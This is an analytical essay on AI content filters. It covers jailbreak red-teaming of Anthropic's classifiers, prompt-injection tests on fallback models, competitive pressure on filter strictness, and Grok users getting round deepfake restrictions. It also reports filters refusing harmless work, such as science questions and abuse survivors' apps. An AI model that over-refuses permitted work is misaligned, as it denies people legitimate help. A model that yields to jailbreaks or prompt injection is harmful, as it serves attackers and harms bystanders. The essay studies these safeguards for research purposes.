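It is unclear whether this change was a refinement. Anthropic said that the new version was about as robust as the prototype, but its evidence for the new version came from automated tests, whereas people had attacked the prototype. The company then invited the public to attack a demonstration system for a week. The 339 participants it counted spent about 3,700 hours in total, and one team found a universal jailbreak. Participants had only eight questions to get through and received instant grades, which made the task easier. The prototype might also have failed under those conditions, so the demonstration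 does not show whether robustness stayed the same.

The successor allows a better comparison because Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design and measured three newer systems against it. They described the successor in January 2026 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
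|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| First two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the uncertain 0.38 in 2025 to the final 0.05%. Compared with the rebuilt 2025 design, refusals fell by about a third. The 0.05% comes from a month-long shadow deployment, a trial in which a new system normally scores real traffic without acting on it. That figure includes everything the filter flagged, including any requests that really were harmful.

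The final system also held up better under attack. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the rebuilt design's rate, they would have found 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The result is encouraging, but one vulnerability is too few to give a precise rate, and the questions, rewards and protected models differed between rounds. The paid programme also found no universal jailbreak in the first two-stage cascade, but expert testers outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

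### How two stages cut both costs and wrong blocks

In a two-stage cascade, the first stage uses little computation and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier instead of blocking them, so it can be oversensitive. Its false positives require some extra computation but don't lead directly to refusals. In the final system, the first stage passes on about 5.5% of traffic and the system blocks 0.05%, so the stronger classifier clears roughly 99 of every 100 exchanges that the first stage flags.

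The risk is that the first stage fails to flag a harmful exchange, which then never reaches the second. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage of their earlier cascade to flag the vast majority of the attacks they had collected.

The savings follow from simple arithmetic. If the stages cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange, and the first passes on a share e, then

$$\text{average cost} = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

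In the earlier cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so average compute was 0.43c₂. The final system's first stage, the probe, uses almost no extra compute because it reuses numbers the protected model already computed. It passes on 5.5% of traffic, so average compute falls to about 0.055c₂, the eightfold saving the paper reports.

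The probe also helps with accuracy. During training, the team averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time, so one alarming word wouldn't be enough to trigger it. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the probe's score with the classifier's, giving the probe slightly more weight. The two tend to make different mistakes, and together they caught more attacks than either did alone. But scientists may benefit less than other users, because the probe on its own flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did.

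The claims about compute use different baselines. The paper's "40x" reduction is relative to the single classifier that scores question and answer together, which uses the most compute of any system in the table. Relative to the rebuilt 2025 design, the reduction is about 29-fold. The 23.7% from 2025 and the roughly 1% in Anthropic's summary instead compare the filter's compute with that of the protected model. The figures are roughly consistent, since dividing 23.7% by 29 gives 0.8%. But Anthropic calculated the 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4 and tested the 2025 filter on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the same filter adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more compute.

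### When a fallback gives a less cautious answer

Blocking too much can also make a system less safe. Anthropic ran an automated audit of misbehaviour on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with about 720 scenarios per model. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser filters for vetted users. Fable 5.1 scored as slightly less aligned because when its filter triggered, an older model took over and answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. In this comparison, Mythos 5.1 kept every filter except the one for hacking, and those filters blocked requests outright instead of passing them to another model.

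The older models are also less capable of giving dangerous help. Anthropic adds that at scores this low, the audit mostly measures whether a model is willing to help slightly, not how much damage the help could do. The blog post by paddo quotes the main finding without this qualification and calls the safety mechanism the system's weakest link.

Prompt injection tests by the security firm Gray Swan give that criticism some support. In one set of coding tasks, about 64% of requests to Fable 5.1 went to the older Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks were against Opus 4.8, and none were among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison isn't fair, because the filter sends the most suspicious requests to the older model. On another of the firm's benchmarks, attacks rarely succeeded against either model, with rates of 0.06% and 0.07%.

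Passing a dangerous request to a less capable model makes sense even if that model is a little more willing to help. But if the request is harmless, the user gets a weaker model that may be easier to hijack, and nobody is any safer. Fixing that false positive improves both usefulness and safety. Anthropic could also reduce the problem by choosing a more robust fallback model, so the finding only partly supports loosening the filter.

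### Who decides what counts as an error

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the filters, wrote the questions, decided what counted as a successful attack and ran the paid testing. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and the research group FAR.AI for attacking versions of the system, but the published vulnerability rates come from Anthropic's own programme.

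Outside testers don't fully solve this. Trajectory Labs, a firm Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's hacking filter and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that one was permitted work and the other ten relied on requests that its policy allows. In four cases the testers got a working attack, but only with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic may well be right that Fable 5.1 added little, but it decided which findings violated a policy it had written itself.

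Rewriting the rules can distort the false positive rate as well as the catch rate. Anthropic's system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", which leaves out harmless requests blocked as a deliberate safety margin. Once a company no longer intends to block some type of request, removing those blocks looks like a gain in accuracy. Outsiders could distinguish the effect of new rules from that of a better classifier if the company scored the old and new filters on the same requests under both sets of rules.

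A company can also use a real gain in accuracy to make its filter more lenient, as the previous section showed. Cunningham and colleagues don't appear to have done that. Between the rebuilt 2025 design and the final system, refusals fell by about a third, while the measured rate of serious vulnerabilities fell by almost three quarters. In the last step, from the first cascade to the final system, refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050%. A team that cared only about reducing complaints would have had little reason to accept that increase.

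That team published its refusal rate next to its vulnerability rate, so readers could see how much any leniency had increased vulnerability. A product's maintainers can raise the threshold on the same classifier without repeating the attacks, and the earlier vulnerability rate would then no longer describe the filter in use.

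## The view that competition decides how strict a filter can be

On this view, competition limits how strict a filter can be, whatever its maintainers think of its false positives. Even a team that weighs misses against false positives correctly may be unable to keep the threshold it chooses. If a rival sells a similar model with a looser filter, customers who keep getting blocked can switch to it, and so can people with harmful plans. The strict company then loses revenue and prevents less harm than it hoped.

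### The alignment tax

The disadvantage of a stricter filter is usually called an alignment tax, meaning the extra money or time a safer system takes, or the performance it loses, compared with a less safe one. The EA Forum's reference entry *alignment tax* credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two ways to deal with it, citing his talk *Current work in AI alignment* (2020). Developers can find ways to pay the tax, for instance by coordinating so that nobody pays it alone, or look for methods that reduce it. For filters, an industry agreement to block the same requests would help companies pay the tax, and a classifier with fewer false positives would reduce it.

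Askell, Bai, Chen and colleagues measured the alignment tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They found that simple methods, such as prompting a language model to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, did not compromise the performance of large models. A filter can reduce a model's usefulness even when such methods barely affect it, because it prevents the model from answering some requests at all.

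In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, defined a performance tax as the ability a model loses compared with an unaligned version, a development tax as the money and effort spent on alignment, and a time-to-deployment tax as the delay before release. He argued that competition makes the performance tax especially damaging. If two companies have equally capable models but safety measures make one worse at some task, customers who care about that task have a reason to leave. He thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers who use a model through an API can switch easily.

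That 10% refers to computation. In Leike's scheme, if the safer model needs T% more compute to match the other model's performance, the tax is T%. Suppose the safer model needs four attempts on 10% of tasks and one on the rest. It then averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 attempts, so the tax is 30%. (Leike's post gives 40% for this case, which counts the first of the four attempts as an extra.) But the measure doesn't work for a filter that blocks a subject, because no amount of extra compute will produce an answer.

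### How a filter's costs reach customers

Filters now need little compute, around 1% of what the protected model uses in Anthropic's recent design. Delay to the release matters more, and a company can reduce it by accepting more false positives. In its June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic says it tuned the filters conservatively so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". A more precise classifier would presumably have taken longer to build. Anthropic didn't mention rivals here, but a company in a hurry to beat them might make the same choice, and competition would then lead to a stricter filter at launch.

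The announcement put the cost at less than 5% of sessions. An average like this can understate the effect on long tasks, where one interruption is enough to spoil hours of work. Anthropic tested teams of Fable 5.1 agents on rebuilding computer programs, with the filters on and another model, Opus 5, as the fallback. The fallback handled under 1% of turns, but it took over at least once in 72% of attempts. If each turn triggers the filter with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one trigger in n turns is

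$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With q at 0.5% and 250 turns, that is about 71%. Real triggers probably cluster in certain tasks, so the formula is only a rough guide.

A refusal can end a task that a fallback would let continue. LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 on biological data analysis in *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*. On several benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had started work. The median interrupted run had already executed four commands. LatchBio recommended turning on a fallback to avoid losing that progress.

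### The same model with and without a filter

A filter's effect on a published score is usually hard to separate from the model's own ability. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are an exception because they are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of 66 command-line tasks in areas such as computational biology, physics simulation and programming graphics chips.

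A footnote on the launch page, as quoted by paddo, attributes the 5.1-point gap to tasks on which Anthropic's "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The system card gives no reason for the gap. Since the footnote refers to earlier filters, the gap may overstate how much the filter released with Fable 5.1 lowers the score.

The size of the drop is also uncertain, though the filter very likely did lower the score. Mythos 5.1 made 660 attempts and Fable 5.1 made 990. Treating every attempt as independent gives the difference a standard error of about 2.5 points and a 95% range from just above 0 to about 10 points. Both configurations faced the same tasks, which probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

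Nor does the gap show how often the filter triggered. Let f be the share of attempts it affected, a the unfiltered model's success rate on those attempts, and b the success rate once the filter had stepped in. Then

$$\text{gap} = f\,(a-b)$$

If 61% of the affected attempts would have succeeded without the filter and all of them fail with it, a gap of 5.1 points means the filter affected about 8% of attempts. If a fallback model succeeds on 40% of the affected attempts, the same gap means the filter affected about 24% of all attempts. According to paddo, blocked tasks on this benchmark went to Opus 4.8, while blocked tasks on two other benchmarks scored zero.

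The formula also implies that a filter can lower scores further without triggering more often. If the main model improves and its fallback doesn't, a − b grows and so does the gap. The previous pair, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, scored 45% and 42% on the same benchmark. The difference between a three-point gap and a five-point gap could easily be noise, but a widening gap would be unsurprising if developers improved their best models faster than the fallbacks.

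The main limitation for the argument about competition is that Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with a version that had no safeguards, while rival companies filter their models too. A customer choosing between two products cares about the difference in how much their filters reduce performance, which could be much smaller than 5.1 points. Measuring that difference would require running each rival's model with and without its filter, and most companies don't give outsiders access to an unfiltered version.

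### When refusals count as failures

A June 2026 test produced a much larger drop. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which put it second among the models the firm had tested. When refusals counted as failures, its score fell to 55.56% and its rank to 94th.

The higher score includes answers from a second model. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the firm saw so many refusals, especially on biology and hacking, that it let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused. The scores differ by the share of questions that Opus 4.8 got right, 37.6%, so the filter must have diverted at least that share. Fable 5 itself answered at least 55.56% of the questions, so the filter can't have diverted more than 44.4%. The filter therefore diverted roughly two in five questions away from the model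 that Vals AI was testing.

The lower score is very weak evidence of what the model knows. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reported 94% on GPQA Diamond and considered the test saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models. The fallback restored nearly all of the lost points because the older model could answer these questions too. It would restore fewer on harder work.

The relevant score depends on whether the fallback is on. Users of Anthropic's own apps would have seen performance close to the 93% score, while a business that hadn't turned on the fallback in the API would have got no answer to two fifths of these questions. Very few customers send many graduate science questions, however, and on the Vals Index, Vals AI's overall measure, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

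The September results are similarly uneven. In *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Vals AI ran the newer model with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, then recalculated the model's scores, counting every task that had used a fallback as failed.

| Fable 5.1 on Vals AI's tests | Fallback work counted | Fallback work marked as failed |
|---|---|---|
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
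| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% |
| Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |

Fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks on the SRE test, compared with 23 of 267 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The filter would be a serious obstacle for a company that wanted a model to look after its servers, but a law firm could ignore it. This fits Leike's description of customers who leave over one particular ability. Competition is therefore likely to put pressure on certain parts of a filter, and an AI company could keep its filter strict on most subjects while loosening it on one.

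### Why two firms might both loosen

Suppose two firms sell equally capable models in a market worth 100 units of profit. If their filters are equally strict, each earns 50. If only one has a loose filter, it takes 10 units of profit from the other. Each loose filter also causes 30 units of expected harm. The firm using it pays for 3 of these through lawsuits and lost reputation, and strangers bear the other 27. Each cell gives firm A's profit, then firm B's.

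| | B stays strict | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| A stays strict | 50, 50 | 40, 57 |
| A loosens | 57, 40 | 47, 47 |

Whatever B does, A earns 7 more by loosening its filter. The same is true for B, so both loosen and each earns 47, less than the 50 each would have earned if both had stayed strict. Neither gains customers, and strangers suffer 54 units of harm. Either firm could have foreseen this and still loosened, because it would have earned only 40 if it alone had stayed strict.

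*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a much harsher contest, in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The danger can increase with more teams, more enmity between them and, surprisingly, more knowledge of one another's capabilities.

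In the version where everyone's capability is public, and in the extreme case where a team regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster, the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up (up to the maximum of 1) but no higher. If it went higher, the runner-up could win while keeping some safety of its own, and would prefer that to losing.

A chatbot company that loses some customers to a rival with a looser filter still has the others, and it can change its own filter the next month. The model assumes that one winner takes everything, so it is a poor guide to how quickly filters would loosen. But its point about leads still applies, because a company whose chatbot is far better than the alternatives can block a good deal of what its customers want before another product becomes more attractive to them.

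Fable 5 had that kind of lead. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes its filters as almost certainly stricter than those on any other frontier model. Fable 5 still ranked first on the main index of Artificial Analysis (2026), even with fallbacks counted. Three months later, Fable 5.1 scored well above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 37.3% on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard. The lead would have been 23.6 points without a filter, and the filter reduced it by about a fifth.

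The filter doesn't seem to be why Fable 5 came second to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Fable 5 scored 22.0% overall against GPT-5.5's 24.0%, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* also reports that it was slightly behind, by 22.8% to 23.8%, even on the tasks it answered without the fallback.

AI models don't keep a lead over their competitors for long. Soon after Fable 5.1 came out, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and claimed that it beat Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to BGR's *Claude Fable 5.1 Vs Claude Mythos 5.1*. It was reasonable for OpenAI to choose the filtered model for this comparison, since that is the one most people can buy. If competition limits how strict a filter can be, the pressure to loosen Fable's filters should have increased after Astra's release.

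### When the race argument fails

In the two-firm example, let g be the profit a firm takes from its rival by loosening its filter, and ℓ the part of the resulting harm that the firm itself bears. Loosening is worthwhile only if g is greater than ℓ. With g at 10 and ℓ at 3, it is worthwhile, but several things could reverse this.

One is liability. If each firm had to pay for more than a third of the harm its own filter let through, ℓ would exceed 10 and both would stay strict. Only the cost of a firm's own misses affects its choice. Suppose a scandal at either firm costs *both* of them 3, perhaps because lawmakers react against the whole industry. If both loosen, each gets 44 instead of 47. But either firm still gains 7 by loosening, since it suffers from its rival's misses whatever it does.

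A shared downside can still be useful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists it among five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. The others are trust that the rest will cooperate, a large benefit if everyone does, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, and a small gain for one that doesn't cooperate when the others do. In the example, a shared downside raises the value of an agreement to stay strict from 3 units per firm to 6. The firms would still need a way to stop each other from breaking the agreement.

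Some buyers will also pay for safety. A company that runs a homework helper for children wants a filter against abusive language because its customers would see the abuse and blame the company. A filter against biological weapons mostly benefits strangers, and the buyer has to deal with its false positives. Leike noted that most of OpenAI's customers preferred a model trained to follow instructions over a raw model of similar size, which amounts to a *negative* tax. In separate human evaluations, a small model of this kind beat a raw one more than a hundred times its size. He added that this result left out content restrictions, which may carry their own tax. Customers' preference for well-behaved models therefore doesn't show that they would pay for strict filters.

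Competition puts little pressure on companies to loosen a filter that refuses almost no legitimate requests, because almost no customers have a reason to leave. Anthropic's best published design refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, which is probably low enough for most customers. Filters have refused a far larger share of legitimate requests in biology and security work.

Verified access can also keep the customers most likely to leave, without loosening the filter for everyone else. Anthropic offers it to life scientists on Mythos 5.1 and plans to offer it to security professionals. Anthropic also uses Mythos 5.1 to run Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes. Any enterprise customer can buy the scanner and get the model's findings, but can't ask the model arbitrary questions. Both arrangements reduce g, though they do less for a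 student or a small laboratory that can't qualify.

### Have customers actually left over a filter?

Leike's own example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with conservative safety measures that interfered with some legitimate uses. Two competitors with fewer restrictions, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, became more widely used. He warned that this was only a correlation because the products differed in other ways. One large difference was that anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it for free.

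There is only one report for Fable, and it is second-hand. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the filter's interventions. Users who want to rely less on a product may still keep using it. Perla's users had also chosen a service for switching between models, so they were probably more willing to switch than most customers, and his business benefits when customers don't want to depend on a single supplier.

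Other complaints about Fable 5 make it even harder to isolate the filter's effect. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists refusals of harmless science questions alongside a high price and the model's absence from most subscription plans. A customer who switched to the cheaper Opus 5 in July might have done so for any of these reasons, and would still have been paying Anthropic. Fable 5.1, released in September, reduced false positives but also cut by 75% the price of reusing text the model had already processed, so any later rise in sales would be just as hard to interpret. Axios described the release as a whole as an effort to retain customers, which suggests that Anthropic worried about losing them but doesn't show how many it lost.

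There is even less evidence of a company loosening a filter and citing a rival's conduct as the reason. Anthropic told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the filters over time. Its later announcements presented the changes mainly as improvements in accuracy. A company under competitive pressure would have good reason to describe its changes that way, so the lack of an admission is weak evidence either way.

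Anthropic has made a similar argument in another setting. When it brought Fable 5 back after a withdrawal, it had to answer a report that someone had used the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. It was arguing that the reported technique had exposed nothing unique to Fable 5.

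The same reasoning could justify loosening. If a rival's model already answers a question, blocking that question prevents little harm, because an attacker can ask the rival's model instead. A miss therefore does less harm, and the threshold that balances misses against false positives rises. But the rival can make the same argument, and then each company treats the other's leniency as a reason for its own. The argument is also weaker for attackers who try only one product, or who need the strongest model's help.

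The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

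## The view that scandal, law and liability push filters the other way

Customers and rivals give maintainers reasons to loosen a filter, but courts, regulators and newspapers can give them reasons to tighten it. On this view, the pressure can go either way, and maintainers mostly correct whichever kind of error harms them more. Much of the evidence comes from companies that host other people's posts online, which have removed a lot of lawful material when they faced legal risk.

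### What websites remove when they face legal risk

In many countries, a company isn't liable for an illegal post on its website until someone reports it. The company must then remove the post quickly or risk liability. Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, explain why it is often rational for companies to remove too much. Checking a complaint costs money and may not settle whether the post is illegal. Companies can also be fined for leaving an illegal post up, but they face hardly any penalty for removing a legal one.

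Dara (2011), in *Intermediary Liability in India*, tested how websites respond to liability by sending deliberately flawed takedown notices to seven well-known search engines and hosts. India had just introduced rules that gave websites 36 hours to act on a notice. Six of the seven removed the material. On a news site, he chose a reader's comment attacking student protesters and added his own, which agreed only that students shouldn't resort to violence. He then reported both comments, making ten allegations, including that they were hateful and defamatory. Both were gone when he checked twelve days later, and nobody had told him which allegations had succeeded.

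Only one company refused. Dara had complained that a page selling nappies was "harming minors", arguing that a child left too long in a wet nappy would get a rash. The company's lawyers called the complaint frivolous and threatened him with legal action.

Seven companies is a small sample, and Dara had no comparison group of websites without legal risk. A news site might delete a reader's comment on request because it has no reason to keep it. Fiala and Husovec cite some evidence that fear of liability plays a part. In 29 interviews by Urban and colleagues, providers reported that the risk of liability might lead them to remove too much. The same research found possible flaws in 70.3% of a large set of copyright notices, and Google removed 58.8% of the links. If the possibly flawed notices listed about as many links each as the others, at least 29% of all the links were removed despite a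 possible flaw in the notice. A flawed notice can still point to a real infringement, though, so the share of links that were removed but led to lawful material was probably lower.

The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing Torrents of Hate or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024) reports that between 87.5% and 99.7% of deleted comments were legal, depending on the sample. According to Tech Policy Press, the comments came from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. These figures are more striking, but they are weaker evidence of the law's effect. If 99% of all comments are legal, about 99% of comments deleted at random would be legal too. Pages can also delete spam and insults under their own rules, whatever the law requires.

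The research is also somewhat one-sided. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) lists such studies and notes that many come from academics or advocates with a particular interest in free expression. It hopes for more data on illegal material that companies leave up. One study on the list, by Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren, examined copyright requests against Israeli sites and found that at least 88% identified clear infringements. Still, the field experiments make it hard to believe that companies always become more permissive.

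### Whose complaints reach the company

Someone harmed by an illegal post can report it, and the report starts a legal deadline. People whose posts are removed rarely object. According to Fiala and Husovec, formal challenges often follow fewer than 1% of removals. A chatbot operator faces the opposite pressure, because the person blocked is its customer and the person harmed by a response the filter misses is often a stranger.

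The earlier threshold rule, in which a team feels a fraction d of the cost of a miss, can cover both cases. If the team also feels only a fraction e of the cost of a false positive, the filter blocks when

$$\Lambda > \frac{e}{d} \cdot \frac{C}{H} \cdot \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

When e and d are equal, they cancel, so a company that ignores half of both costs still picks the right threshold. It loosens the filter too much when e is larger than d and blocks too much when e is smaller. In the earlier example with two normal curves, setting e to 0.1 and d to 1 lowers the threshold from 1.36 to about 0.59. The filter then catches 99% of harmful requests instead of 95%, but it blocks 28% of harmless ones instead of 8.8%. Under the costs assumed in that example, this threshold is too low.

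Google has a poor record of removing too much over copyright, according to Fiala and Husovec, but it disputes many requests under Europe's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to drop results about them. They suggest that complete results are part of what makes a search engine worth using. In a laboratory game, they gave creators a way to appeal removals to an outside body, with the provider paying the fee when it lost. Providers removed less of the lawful content, and more of the final decisions were correct, mainly because creators took the initiative.

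An AI company sells answers, so it is closer to a search engine than to a newspaper deciding whether to publish a stranger's comment. The legal risk would probably have to be much larger to make an AI company block too much than to make a newspaper do so.

### Grok in January 2026

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on his social network, X. Users could reply to someone's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Such pictures were already appearing in May 2025, and by late December they had become a craze. Paul Bouchaud of the non-profit AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and 2% showed people who appeared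 to be 18 or younger. The 2% figure is rough because an AI model estimated the ages, and the 53% figure doesn't separate pictures made with consent from those made without it.

Governments reacted within days. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January. On 9 January, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*, xAI restricted image generation in Grok's replies on X to paying subscribers. Anyone could still alter pictures with X's editing button or on the separate Grok site and app. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so on 11 January.

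On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X. According to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026), X risked a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, and in the worst case a court order requiring internet providers to block the site.

California announced an investigation on 14 January, and X announced restrictions on content the same day. X's safety team said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to the German broadcaster DW. X also began to block some image generation by location. It kept the payment requirement for the Grok account as an "extra layer of protection", according to Channels TV's *Musk’s Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash* (2026). X called its main change "technological measures", which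 could mean an external filter, a retrained model or both.

The measures didn't work well at first. A day later, The Washington Times (2026) noted that multiple reports suggested people could still undress others in existing pictures. On 26 January, reporters found that verified X users and people using the separate site and app could still do it. By then the Philippines had unblocked Grok after xAI promised to remove certain tools, and Malaysia had lifted its ban after X announced new safety measures. Indonesia followed on 1 February. These governments eased their pressure while the filter was still failing elsewhere, though the tool may have behaved differently in their countries because X was blocking by location.

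In March, xAI began requiring payment for image generation on the separate site and app too. In June, people were still using Grok to make and host sexual deepfakes.

A payment requirement is a very poor filter. Suppose that one user in twenty pays, and that paying users send harmful requests at the same rate as everyone else. Restricting the tool to them blocks 95% of harmful requests and 95% of harmless ones, just as random blocking would. A card payment does make users easier to identify, which may deter some of them. xAI acted quickly because of the scandal, but its first step shut out many harmless users without separating their requests from harmful ones.

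### Which harms lead to tighter filters

Grok's pictures were easier to trace to the company than most harms that a filter guards against. Victims could recognise themselves, the pictures appeared under the product's own name, and researchers counted thousands an hour, as Nolan reports. British law already required platforms to take steps to keep people from seeing such images.

Let v be the chance that a miss leads to harm that somebody traces to the company. The first traced case then comes, on average, after 1/v misses. For a picture that a chatbot posts in public, v is close to 1. For a weapons filter, suppose that one miss in 50 leads to harm and that investigators trace one harm in ten to the chatbot. Then v is 1/500, and the first traced case comes, on average, after 500 misses and ten harms. Ten broken-into email accounts may be a tolerable way to learn that a filter is too loose,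 but even one epidemic would be too many.

Visible harms with identifiable victims do seem to get filters tightened, though there is less support for the idea that rare or untraceable harms don't. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post reportedly had more than 47 million views, and Microsoft changed its image generator in response. Companies also seem able to resist their users when the people a filter protects are famous. In July 2026, a Google executive asked users of its Gemini app what it still did badly. Android Authority's *Google asked what Gemini still gets wrong, and users didn't hold back* (2026) reports that many fixes were on the way, but that Google would keep its restrictions on celebrity likenesses as they were.

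But visibility alone wasn't enough. Women had been finding altered pictures of themselves since May 2025, and xAI introduced its restrictions about eight months later, after the number of pictures had surged and several governments had intervened. A case that no journalist covers may have very little effect, even if the person can clearly show what happened.

The second half of the claim needs changing, because some very strict filters guard against harms that nobody has traced to a victim. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with wide safety margins on biology and hacking, apparently as a precaution. The US government's action on the model in June 2026 also fits the claim poorly, since the report Anthropic had to answer described a demonstration rather than harm to a victim. Fear of a harm can therefore lead maintainers to tighten a filter before the harm occurs. But they can't judge from fear alone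 whether they chose the right threshold, so they have to maintain their initial caution despite users' complaints, without fresh evidence to support it.

Filters can also be strict for no obvious reason. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes a search tool that blocked searches for "cannabis" or "joints" in people's own photos, even where the drug is legal. No scandal seems to have led to this, and a clumsy list of forbidden words would be enough to explain it.

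People whom a filter wrongly blocks can also go unnoticed. Techzine reports that a Gemini update stopped apps for survivors of abuse from working properly, in some cases while a user was partway through describing the abuse. Users of one app for people with trauma were told that their experiences were too explicit to process. The cause could equally have been a new version of the model or a new filter. Either way, these users had good reason not to complain in public, so counting complaints would understate the harm to them. A scandal about explicit images could easily lead maintainers to tighten a filter in ways that harm such people.

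### Whether the tightening lasts

One reply is that companies tighten a filter while the press is covering a scandal and quietly loosen it once the coverage ends. If so, a scandal delays the loosening of filters but doesn't reverse it.

Grok's history so far doesn't settle this. The March change tightened access. The deepfakes in June could mean that xAI had relaxed its restrictions, users had found ways round them, or they had never worked. To tell which, someone would have to send the same requests every month, from free and paid accounts in the same countries, and publish how many got through. Nobody seems to have done this for Grok, or for any other AI filter after a scandal.

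Pressure over this harm hasn't faded yet, either. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. It was still giving updates on its Grok investigation in October, nine months after opening it. A company that loosened an image filter under those conditions would be taking a considerable legal risk.

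Regular reporting could make it harder to loosen filters unnoticed. According to Ofcom (2026), X submitted its first quarterly report in October on how it handles suspected hate and terror content that users flag. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) says that Ofcom remained concerned despite some improvement. However, these reports cover how X handles posts, not how many harmful image requests get past Grok's restrictions.

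In January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents and data on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. These may provide better evidence, since investigators might be able to use them to work out which settings changed after the scandal, and when. Until then, the closest thing to a long record is Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's data on nine years of changes to security rules. But they observed no attacks, so their figures can't show what maintainers later did with rules they had tightened after an attack.

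## What happened to earlier filters after users complained

In April 2021 the makers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, added a content filter that enraged players, and they have since replaced most of it. In November 2022 Stability AI released version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, after strictly filtering the images used to train it, and loosened that filter within weeks. Both companies said their filters had produced too many false positives. Neither seems to have published what share of unwanted content its filter caught before or after the change.

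### AI Dungeon's rushed filter

In AI Dungeon, a player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, the company of about 20 people that developed the game, used OpenAI's GPT-3 model. In early 2021 it emerged that some players were using the game to produce sexual stories about children.

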